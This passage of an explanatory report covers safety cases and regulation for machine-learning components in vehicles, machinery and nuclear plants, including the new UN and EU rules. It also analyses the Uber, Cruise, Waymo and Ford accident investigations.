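| 5. Verification | Independent tests on unseen data, and proofs where feasible | Find how much fog makes the detector fail |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the model works inside the system, and plans for monitoring it | Repeat the tests after rounding the weights for the car's computer |

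Each stage has an argument template, which the engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If verification shows that fog is a problem, they go back and change the requirements or collect more foggy images. This makes it harder to train a network first and invent the justification afterwards.

The move from the first stage to the second needs the most scrutiny. Mean average precision combines missed, false and misplaced signs in a single score, so a score of 0.90 doesn't by itself show that the detector finds 95% of signs. The engineers must demonstrate the connection. Paterson and colleagues say so too, but they don't demonstrate it in their example. Their limit on false signs, 1% of frames, would also allow one every ten seconds at ten frames a second, which is safe only if later software filters out most of them.

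Findings from monitoring can send developers back to the earliest stage. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed an unlisted hazard. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on its map, so the team had to revisit the hazard analysis.

AMLAS is demanding even for a small system. It prescribed 34 items for the simulated braking system, which operated on an empty road in good weather. It also deals mainly with supervised learning and covers only the learned component. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

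### Cases for whole vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole driverless vehicle. It lists the topics a safety case must address, including maintenance, software updates and people outside the car, but sets no pass criteria for any of them. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. A developer could use AMLAS to produce the part of a UL 4600 case that deals with the pedestrian detector.

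Companies have published outlines of their safety cases. The truck company Aurora starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, and divides it into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In a 2023 paper, Waymo aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk, and looks for hazards in the car's design, driving behaviour and operation in service. Both outlines cover matters outside AMLAS, such as how the company responds to incidents.

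Outsiders can check these outlines for missing topics but cannot judge most of the evidence, which stays private. The conflicting limits in the simulated braking case became known only because the team published everything. Even then, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

### Adelard's three claims

Adelard identifies three claims that can justify using an AI component:

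- The rest of the system can tolerate the AI's failure without a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but the risk is as low as reasonably practicable because using AI prevents or reduces more significant risks.

None of these is a claim that the AI itself is reliable. Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component, because nobody can fully specify its correct behaviour or list all its failures. It therefore expects the justification to rest mainly on the wider system, including the people who operate it.

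One system can need different claims for different hazards. The driver may prevent some collisions when the simulated braking system misses a pedestrian, but cannot prevent ghost braking, so ghost braking needs a claim about overall benefit. Suppose cars without the system would hit 100 pedestrians over some distance, cars with it would hit 60, and ghost braking would cause five comparable injuries. The system would then prevent 35 injuries overall. The developer would still have to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that no reasonably practicable change, such as a better monitor, would reduce it further.

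If the developer removes the driver, the network and its test results stay the same, but the safety case no longer holds because nobody is left to brake for the pedestrians the network misses. Another component with its own detector would have to brake instead.

### Does arguing for safety make engineers less careful?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence to the contrary. She would rather they try to show that the system is unsafe.

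Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. Writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. About 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when the contractor presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to change their writers' attitude.

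One reply to Leveson is to record objections, called defeaters, in the safety case itself. For the claim that the monitor rejects only objects that are not pedestrians, a defeater might be "it also rejects people in unfamiliar clothing". The engineers must refute it with evidence, change the system or openly accept the remaining doubt. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method that Stroud's colleague Robin Bloomfield developed with John Rushby, each defeater can have its own supporting argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage defeaters. Recording defeaters depends on someone having the time, knowledge and freedom to raise awkward objections.

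An independent reviewer can be that person. British nuclear safety cases have two "legs", one showing that the supplier followed good practice and the other based on checks by people independent of the manufacturer. Engineers cannot count the same technique towards both. Independent reviewers can still overlook problems, as the testers of the simulated braking system did when they passed a result that broke the written requirement.

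Some methods also measure how much each piece of evidence should change an assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor gives even odds that a detector meets its requirement. If a good detector passes an easy test 99% of the time and a bad one passes it 90% of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence only to 52%. Passing a harder test, which good detectors pass 95% of the time and bad ones 10%, would raise it to 90%. These methods therefore favor tests that try to expose faults, which is close to what Leveson wants.

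Small doubts also add up. If a case needs six claims to be true and the assessor is 95% sure of each, confidence in all six is about 74% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 70% if they are not. But these figures depend on the assessor's judgement, and an assessor who had assumed the Nimrod was safe could have assigned 95% to every claim.

### Do safety cases improve safety?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Serious oil and gas leaks on British offshore platforms became less common in the decades after Piper Alpha, but safety cases were not the only change. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, and operators changed their equipment and procedures. A 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill found that support for safety cases came largely from practitioners' experience. Nobody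 has built similar systems with and without safety cases and compared their accidents, and serious accidents are too rare for such a trial to be practical.

The evidence that the work exposes gaps is better. When Borg and colleagues formally inspected their requirements, the reviewers added two: the detector must find pedestrians regardless of their size, and regardless of their appearance. Finding gaps should make a system safer if the developer fixes them, but an inspection record cannot show how many accidents the inspection prevented.

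### Language models as writers and reviewers

A first draft of a large case can take months, so researchers have tried using large language models to write arguments and suggest defeaters. Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on the subject for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Eight described a study of how well the models performed, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that the approach works.

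Some studies tested models on the notation for safety cases, which is explained in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or objections that people had written. In one, a model looked for objections ("defeaters") to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those that people had identified. But the examples predated the models' training cut-offs, so the models might have been repeating text they had seen. The examples were also small, academic and far simpler than a real certification file.

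These experiments used models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Today's models are much stronger, so the old scores are a poor guide to what they can do. A better model could be especially useful for defeaters, because a good objection may reveal a fault that the whole team missed, and an engineer can discard a bad one in a minute. Engineers still have to judge which objections are good, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) looks at automating that judgement.

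Using a language model to write the argument is riskier. Graydon and Lehman point out that thinking about the system is the hard part of a safety case, and that an engineer who only reviews a fluent draft may do less of it. A polished case that nobody has thought through would repeat the problem with the Nimrod's safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models for review as well, a step earlier work had not tried to automate. If similar models write and review a case, they may overlook the same gap.

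Graydon and Lehman want experiments on engineers and models working together, since both affect the result. They also suggest comparing this with a cheaper alternative, giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

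## What must manufacturers and operators show regulators for cars, machinery and nuclear plants?

New UN rules on automated driving require a safety case, and British nuclear operators have needed one for decades. The EU's new machinery law does not require one, even when a machine relies on a neural network to avoid hitting people.

### The UN rules for automated cars

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules with much the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that both apply to vehicles that can do all the driving within their operational design domain. These include SAE level 3 cars, whose driver must take over when asked, and cars with no driver. Neither regulation covers driver assistance that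 a person has to supervise.

An automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is probably stricter than matching the average crash rate, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, Waymo's cars would crash only 36% less often than careful drivers.

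The rules do not specify a crash rate for the careful driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. The requirements are general statements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

Manufacturers have to provide four main kinds of evidence. The examples in the table apply them to the pedestrian-detection network.

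| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, with regular audits | A named person can withdraw a version that misses people in haze |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | An argument that the car slows early enough near parked vans |
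| Tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads | Thousands of simulated step-outs, some repeated on a track with a dummy |
| Monitoring in service | Reports on safety events and yearly performance data | A report on each collision with a pedestrian |

Simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. Suppose a simulated car stops 2 metres short of a test dummy, but the real car stops only half a metre short in the same test. The simulator overestimates the gap by 1.5 metres, so a simulated stop with 1 metre to spare might be a collision on the road. The authority can reject such evidence or ask for demonstrations and further tests.

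After a critical event, the manufacturer must report promptly and, where required, follow up within 30 days. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. The last category could include incidents like Waymo's on Highway 101, where nobody was hurt. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data and let someone shut down the driving system remotely, which would help if a whole fleet had the same fault.

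Sandhu and colleagues list a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the requirements, but they explain that the rules assume the software will not learn in the car. Either way, the safety case describes a fixed version of the software, and the UN's separate rules on updates cover later versions.

### How much is left to judgement?

According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This makes sense because a developer could tune a network to pass any published list of tests, and the earlier arithmetic on failure-free miles shows that no practical test could show that a death rate is very low. But two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions.

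Experts are still discussing basic terms such as "road user". In May 2026, they considered a proposal to count animals as road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to its July meeting. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains the requirements and gives examples, and was due for further work in September.

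The FIA, which represents motoring clubs around the world, welcomed the rules but wants them refined as evidence accumulates. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, describes them as the start of a changing framework rather than final validation of the technology. He expects operating experience to be the true test. He also argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. This matters most at level 3, where a manufacturer might try to blame a driver who took back control two seconds too late.

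### Two sets of rules with different legal effect

UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, which use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The EU already had rules for approving fully automated vehicles (European Commission, 2022), and lawyers expect it to add the UN regulation to its own system.

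Mutual recognition gives a lot of responsibility to the authority that grants an approval. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft also belonged to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and Britain answered that only the granting authority would have them. A manufacturer therefore has some reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest review. Shared guidance should reduce the differences between authorities but cannot remove them.

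The Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to write into national law. China told the UN working group that its own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. Canada ran a consultation in spring 2026, but its manufacturers will not have to follow the template until the government changes Canadian standards.

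### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, instead of seeking type approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards and can require manufacturers to recall defective vehicles.

Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective. A rule that a car must stop from a stated speed within a stated distance qualifies, because any competent laboratory can measure the result. The requirement to be "free from unreasonable risk" is much harder to turn into such a rule. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, but it may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

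Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. In August, Sandhu and colleagues still described the template as unenforceable until each country completed its own rulemaking. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of the agency's existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles. That work can settle how to test a car without a steering wheel, but it doesn't determine whether the car drives safely.

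State permits fill part of this gap, as when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

### Standards that help carmakers build the case

The UN rules do not specify how engineers should examine a neural network. Carmakers can use voluntary standards for that, and two are especially relevant.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, while the older automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a camera that stops sending images. For example, a pedestrian-detection network can miss a construction worker even when the camera, computer and code all work as designed. ISO 21448 treats this as an insufficiency in the intended function, and calls the circumstances that expose it, such as reflective clothing in low sun, triggering conditions.

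The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting the operational design domain. They have to look for unknown hazards using analysis, simulation and driving. The standard structures this search, but no one can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the management of data sets and the argument that the AI is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can connect such a safety argument to measurements in service. For example, an indicator for a person detector might raise an alarm after the detector misses a person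 in five consecutive frames.

At ten frames a second, five misses last half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. The alarm may come too late for the person in front of the car, but the manufacturer learns from it that a claim in the safety case is false. The alarm works only if something else, such as a lidar, detects the person the network missed.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation covers

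Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers of most machines can still assess their own products. They usually do so by following harmonised standards, which give them a legal presumption that the product meets the corresponding requirements.

Certain machines must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. Items 5 and 6 of Part A of Annex I of the regulation extend this duty to safety components, and to systems built into machinery, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. For a built-in system, the duty does not cover the rest of the machine.

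The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues give two possible readings:

- The behaviour evolved during training. A frozen network that stops a tractor for pedestrians then needs a notified body.
- The behaviour continues to evolve after deployment. The frozen network then falls outside these two items, and only a network that learns on the job is covered.

The narrower reading fits the ordinary sense of "evolving" better, but it would make the rule nearly useless, because few manufacturers would put a safety function under the control of a network that keeps learning in service. Oxa, a British company that makes self-driving software for industrial vehicles, favours the wider reading. Its chief executive, Paul Newman, said that machinery relying on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared". Until a court or official guidance settles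 the question, a cautious manufacturer will probably follow the wider reading too, because wrongly relying on the narrower one could mean withdrawing a product from sale.

### How a notified body assesses a machine

A manufacturer can choose among three routes. In a type examination, the notified body examines a sample machine and its documents, and the manufacturer then checks that production matches the sample. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system. Under unit verification, it examines the individual machine, which best suits one-off machines such as a crane built for a particular port.

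The technical file must cover the risk assessment, the protective measures and the test results. If data drive a safety-related control, the file must also describe the control's capabilities and limits. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither this regulation nor the EU AI Act requires a safety case. They recommend one to link the manufacturer's evidence to the notified body's decision.

Conventional tests can mislead an assessor. Locherer and colleagues give the example of using a black cylinder to test whether a sensor detects obstacles. This is reasonable for a laser scanner, because a scanner that detects the cylinder should also detect a leg of similar size and reflectivity. But a neural network could learn to recognise that cylinder perfectly and still miss a person kneeling beside a trailer. To guard against this, the assessor can prepare representative test images that the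 developer has never seen.

No harmonised standard yet explains how to assess a learned safety function. The nearest guidance is ISO's TR 5469, whose usage levels the first section described. It also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which are already available. For class III, nobody has identified methods that would make up for the gaps in the standards.

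TR 5469 uses the class and the usage level together. A small network with a few well-understood inputs might belong in class II even if it makes a safety decision by itself. A very large model might belong in class III and be suitable only for a role with no effect on safety. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but no requirements that an assessor could certify against.

There may also be a shortage of notified bodies that can assess learned safety components, according to a warning cited by Locherer and colleagues. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, says it was the first notified body on the European Commission's list for the new regulation.

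### Oxa's terminal tractor

In December 2026, TÜV SÜD certified a driverless tractor from Oxa that tows trailers around ports and goods yards. Browning (2026) reports in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* that the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and protection against cyberattacks. TÜV SÜD calls it the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Newman's description of it as a "world-first" is a broader claim, because another organisation could already have certified such a machine.

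The terminal tractor seems to be a real example of a machine whose learned component has its own safety function. Unlike Google's cooling system, the tractor could easily injure someone, because it can weigh many tonnes and may work near people on foot.

Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that Oxa takes responsibility as the manufacturer of the complete vehicle, not just as the supplier of its software. A port that buys the tractor must still assess the risks at its own site. The same certified tractor presents very different risks at a port that keeps pedestrians behind fences and at one that lets drivers walk between parked trailers.

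Neither report gives the evidence that persuaded TÜV SÜD. They contain no failure rate, integrity level, speed limit, weather limits or number of tests. They also leave out which of the three routes Oxa used and whether a conventional laser scanner can stop the tractor when the network misses someone. The scanner is the most important omission, because an independent one could let the case rest largely on a device that engineers already know how to verify. Otherwise, the case would depend on the network.

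The missing failure rate would be hard to obtain from operation alone. If collision avoidance had to meet safety integrity level 2, the zero-failure rule would require 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a hundred tractors working day and night about 3.4 years. The first tractors were still on their way to Dubai when TÜV SÜD's decision became public, and European sales start on January 20, 2027. TÜV SÜD must therefore have relied mainly on other evidence, such as the design, the development process and tests.

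An earlier news report of certification claimed more than TÜV SÜD's own description of its work. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported that another company's driverless terminal tractor had been certified under the old directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept, in preparation for further steps towards the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. A sound concept is necessary, but assessing it doesn't show that the finished machine follows it.

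### The amended AI Act

Locherer and colleagues describe how the EU AI Act applied alongside machinery law before the amendment of July 2026. A learned safety component that needed assessment by a notified body counted as high-risk, so its maker also had to meet the Act's requirements on data, risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The notified body could examine the training data, get access to the model and ask for more evidence. The manufacturer would then sign one declaration covering both laws.

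The amendment postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The two new dates apply to different groups of systems:

- December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. These include safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already come under EU product-safety law.

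Machinery belongs to the second group, but the deal that EU negotiators announced in May 2026 also took it out of the Act's direct application and gave the European Commission the power to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. The Act already handles cars and aircraft in a similar way, through their own sectors' laws. The AI requirements for a future version of Oxa's tractor will therefore probably be additions that the Commission writes into the machinery rules.

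For at least part of 2027 and 2028, notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions before those additions apply. They can still ask about training data as part of the technical file, but they will have less detailed law to cite if a manufacturer resists.

### Nuclear plants

Britain has no separate approval scheme for AI in nuclear plants. Nuclear site operators must justify their safety systems to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which commissioned Adelard's work. Adelard's conclusions are advice to ONR, not rules, but they show how an operator might make its case.

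Here too, the remaining risk must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means that an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a robot carries drums of waste around a site, and its network sometimes fails to detect people. Even if the operator can show that the robot spares workers a dose of radiation and causes fewer accidents than a human driver, it would still have to fit a bumper switch if a cheap one could cut the motor on contact. It would also have to limit the robot to walking pace if the robot could do its job just as well at that speed.

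British nuclear practice calls for both good development work and independent checks, and Adelard explains why a learned component makes both harder. Development methods for AI are still experimental and change quickly, so developers have little settled good practice to follow. Independent engineers can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program running the network will not crash, but often they can only test the network itself.

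Adelard therefore starts with the hazards of the whole system and then examines the AI component. It is also cautious about autonomy, so it advises starting with systems that have limited control at most.

Some of the groundwork still needs research. Adelard recommends a survey of how nuclear companies and their suppliers want to use AI in the near future, and a better definition of AI failure. The definition matters because a robot may take a sensible route to its goal that no engineer expected. If a monitor or operator wrongly flags this as a fault and stops the robot partway, it may end up in a worse place than either end of the route.

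Designers can sometimes tune a component so that its mistakes are harmless. For instance, a face-recognition lock can refuse entry whenever the match is uncertain, to keep out intruders. But refusing entry is not always safe, because the lock could also keep out an engineer who has to deal with a fault.

### The same network under different rules

Suppose a developer wants to use one pedestrian-detection network in a car, a port tractor and a vehicle at a nuclear site. The table compares what would happen under each set of rules.

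| Product | Who assesses it | Main evidence | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car under UN Regulation 185 | The authority that grants type approval | Audited management system, safety case, tests and reports from service | The complete driving system |
| Car in the United States | The manufacturer, with state permits for driverless use in some states | Tests against federal standards, none of them specific to automated driving | The vehicle's compliance with each standard |
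| Tractor in the EU from January 2027 | A notified body, if the network ensures a safety function | Technical file, plus an examination of the type, the quality system or the unit | The learned safety system, within a machine that the manufacturer declares safe |
| Vehicle at a British nuclear site | The operator, whose case ONR can examine | Safety case with good development practice and independent checks | The whole system and the people who run it |

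The rules for cars and machinery differ most in what triggers an assessment. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated driving, describes the UN rules as technology neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A car that drove entirely by hand-written rules would therefore need the same safety case as one with an end-to-end neural network. On the wider reading of the Machinery Regulation, however, replacing a tractor's laser scanner and written rule with a network can trigger assessment by a notified body, even if the tractor behaves exactly as before.

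Neither approach requires as much scrutiny of how developers build a network as aviation's draft standard does. Judging the complete system lets a manufacturer compensate for a weak network with a lower speed, a second sensor or a fence, but it also makes the approval weaker evidence that the network would be safe in another system. If the tractor is safe because it moves slowly and a scanner backs up its network, its certificate is little evidence that the same network could safely drive a car at 50 km/h.

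## What have accidents revealed about these methods?

Companies keep most of the evidence in their safety cases private, but after a serious accident investigators can obtain sensor logs, internal messages and interviews with staff. Their reports are the most detailed public record of how learned components fail in use.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

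The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
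| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had no default prediction that anyone would cross the road there.

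Classification was presumably the learned part of this process. Engineers wrote the rule that discarded her path and the rules for emergencies. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that avoiding her would take harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent violent stops for false alarms and to let the safety driver take over. The driver got no warning until that second ended, when the system sounded an alert. Because the system was not designed to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, it planned only a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

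A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the delay would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Uber later removed the delay and raised this limit to 20 m/s² each second. With both changes, and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British laboratory's track tests with a dummy, the brake also avoided the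 collision or greatly reduced the speed.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named her inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely reviewed the video, and it had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

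People watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, so better software can make human supervision less effective. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles but the driver now catches only 90%, the rate of uncorrected mistakes stays at one every 100,000 miles.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

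The fullest account of the Cruise crash comes from two reports that the company commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Parts of Exponent's report are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

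On October 2, 2023, a woman crossed against the signal in front of a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan as they pulled away from a traffic light. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. She did, but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the robotaxi may have broken the law even though the prediction was right.

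The robotaxi's software had calculated paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. Less than a second later, the robotaxi's software stopped tracking her reliably. She then entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Braking immediately would have avoided her, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later.

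The robotaxi stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over because its collision-detection system had wrongly identified a side impact, and it dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already moving again. A camera on its left side showed her legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. The robotaxi stopped because its wheels were slipping. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

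More than 100 Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators the next day. NHTSA received the full video that day, but Cruise's written reports of October 3 and October 11 both left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says Cruise did not disclose it at their first meeting. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Cruise played or tried to play the video for officials, but connection problems sometimes kept them from seeing the dragging, and nobody pointed it out. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

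The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, often after slowing or stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

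The first known incident happened on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault.

The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by late November, and Community Impact (2025) reported that five of them came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that it had updated the software. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, but a 20th violation occurred on December 1, two weeks after Waymo had announced that the fix was complete. The district's count reached 23 in January 2026, according to Education Week (2026).

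At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a January 12 incident in Austin. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it has added a March 25 violation, reported by Talk1370, to its investigation.

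On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's software fix for school-bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents has not been disclosed, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

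The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Installation ended only eight weeks after the first known incident, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after installation ended. Suppose NHTSA's count covers that whole year and the cars passed buses a third as often after the fix. About two-thirds of the incidents would still have come after the fix, though the problem would also be far from solved.

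None of the incidents covered by the recall involved a collision. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries.

### Ford's hands-free driver assistance

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on highways while the driver watches the road without holding the wheel. In February and March 2024, two Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia and killed three people. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impacts.

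In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), whose findings it adopted on March 31, the NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It blamed the Philadelphia driver's failure to respond partly on alcohol, according to its summary. Particle News adds that the driver-monitoring camera missed long periods of inattention and that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking.

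Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such failures.

### Where the errors were

The investigators did not always specify which software was learned, so the second column of the table is partly inference.

| Case | Learned component | Rules and architecture | Human supervision | Company conduct |
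|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Kept changing its classification of the woman | Discarded her path, delayed braking and disabled the Volvo's brake | Safety driver watched a phone | Cut the crew and rarely checked the video |
| Cruise | Lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her | Pulled over without checking for a person underneath | Remote staff connected too late | Left the dragging out of two reports |
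| Waymo | New predictions wrongly implied that the car was blocking the bus | Put clearing the way above staying stopped | Remote assistant gave a wrong answer in January | Declined to suspend service around schools |
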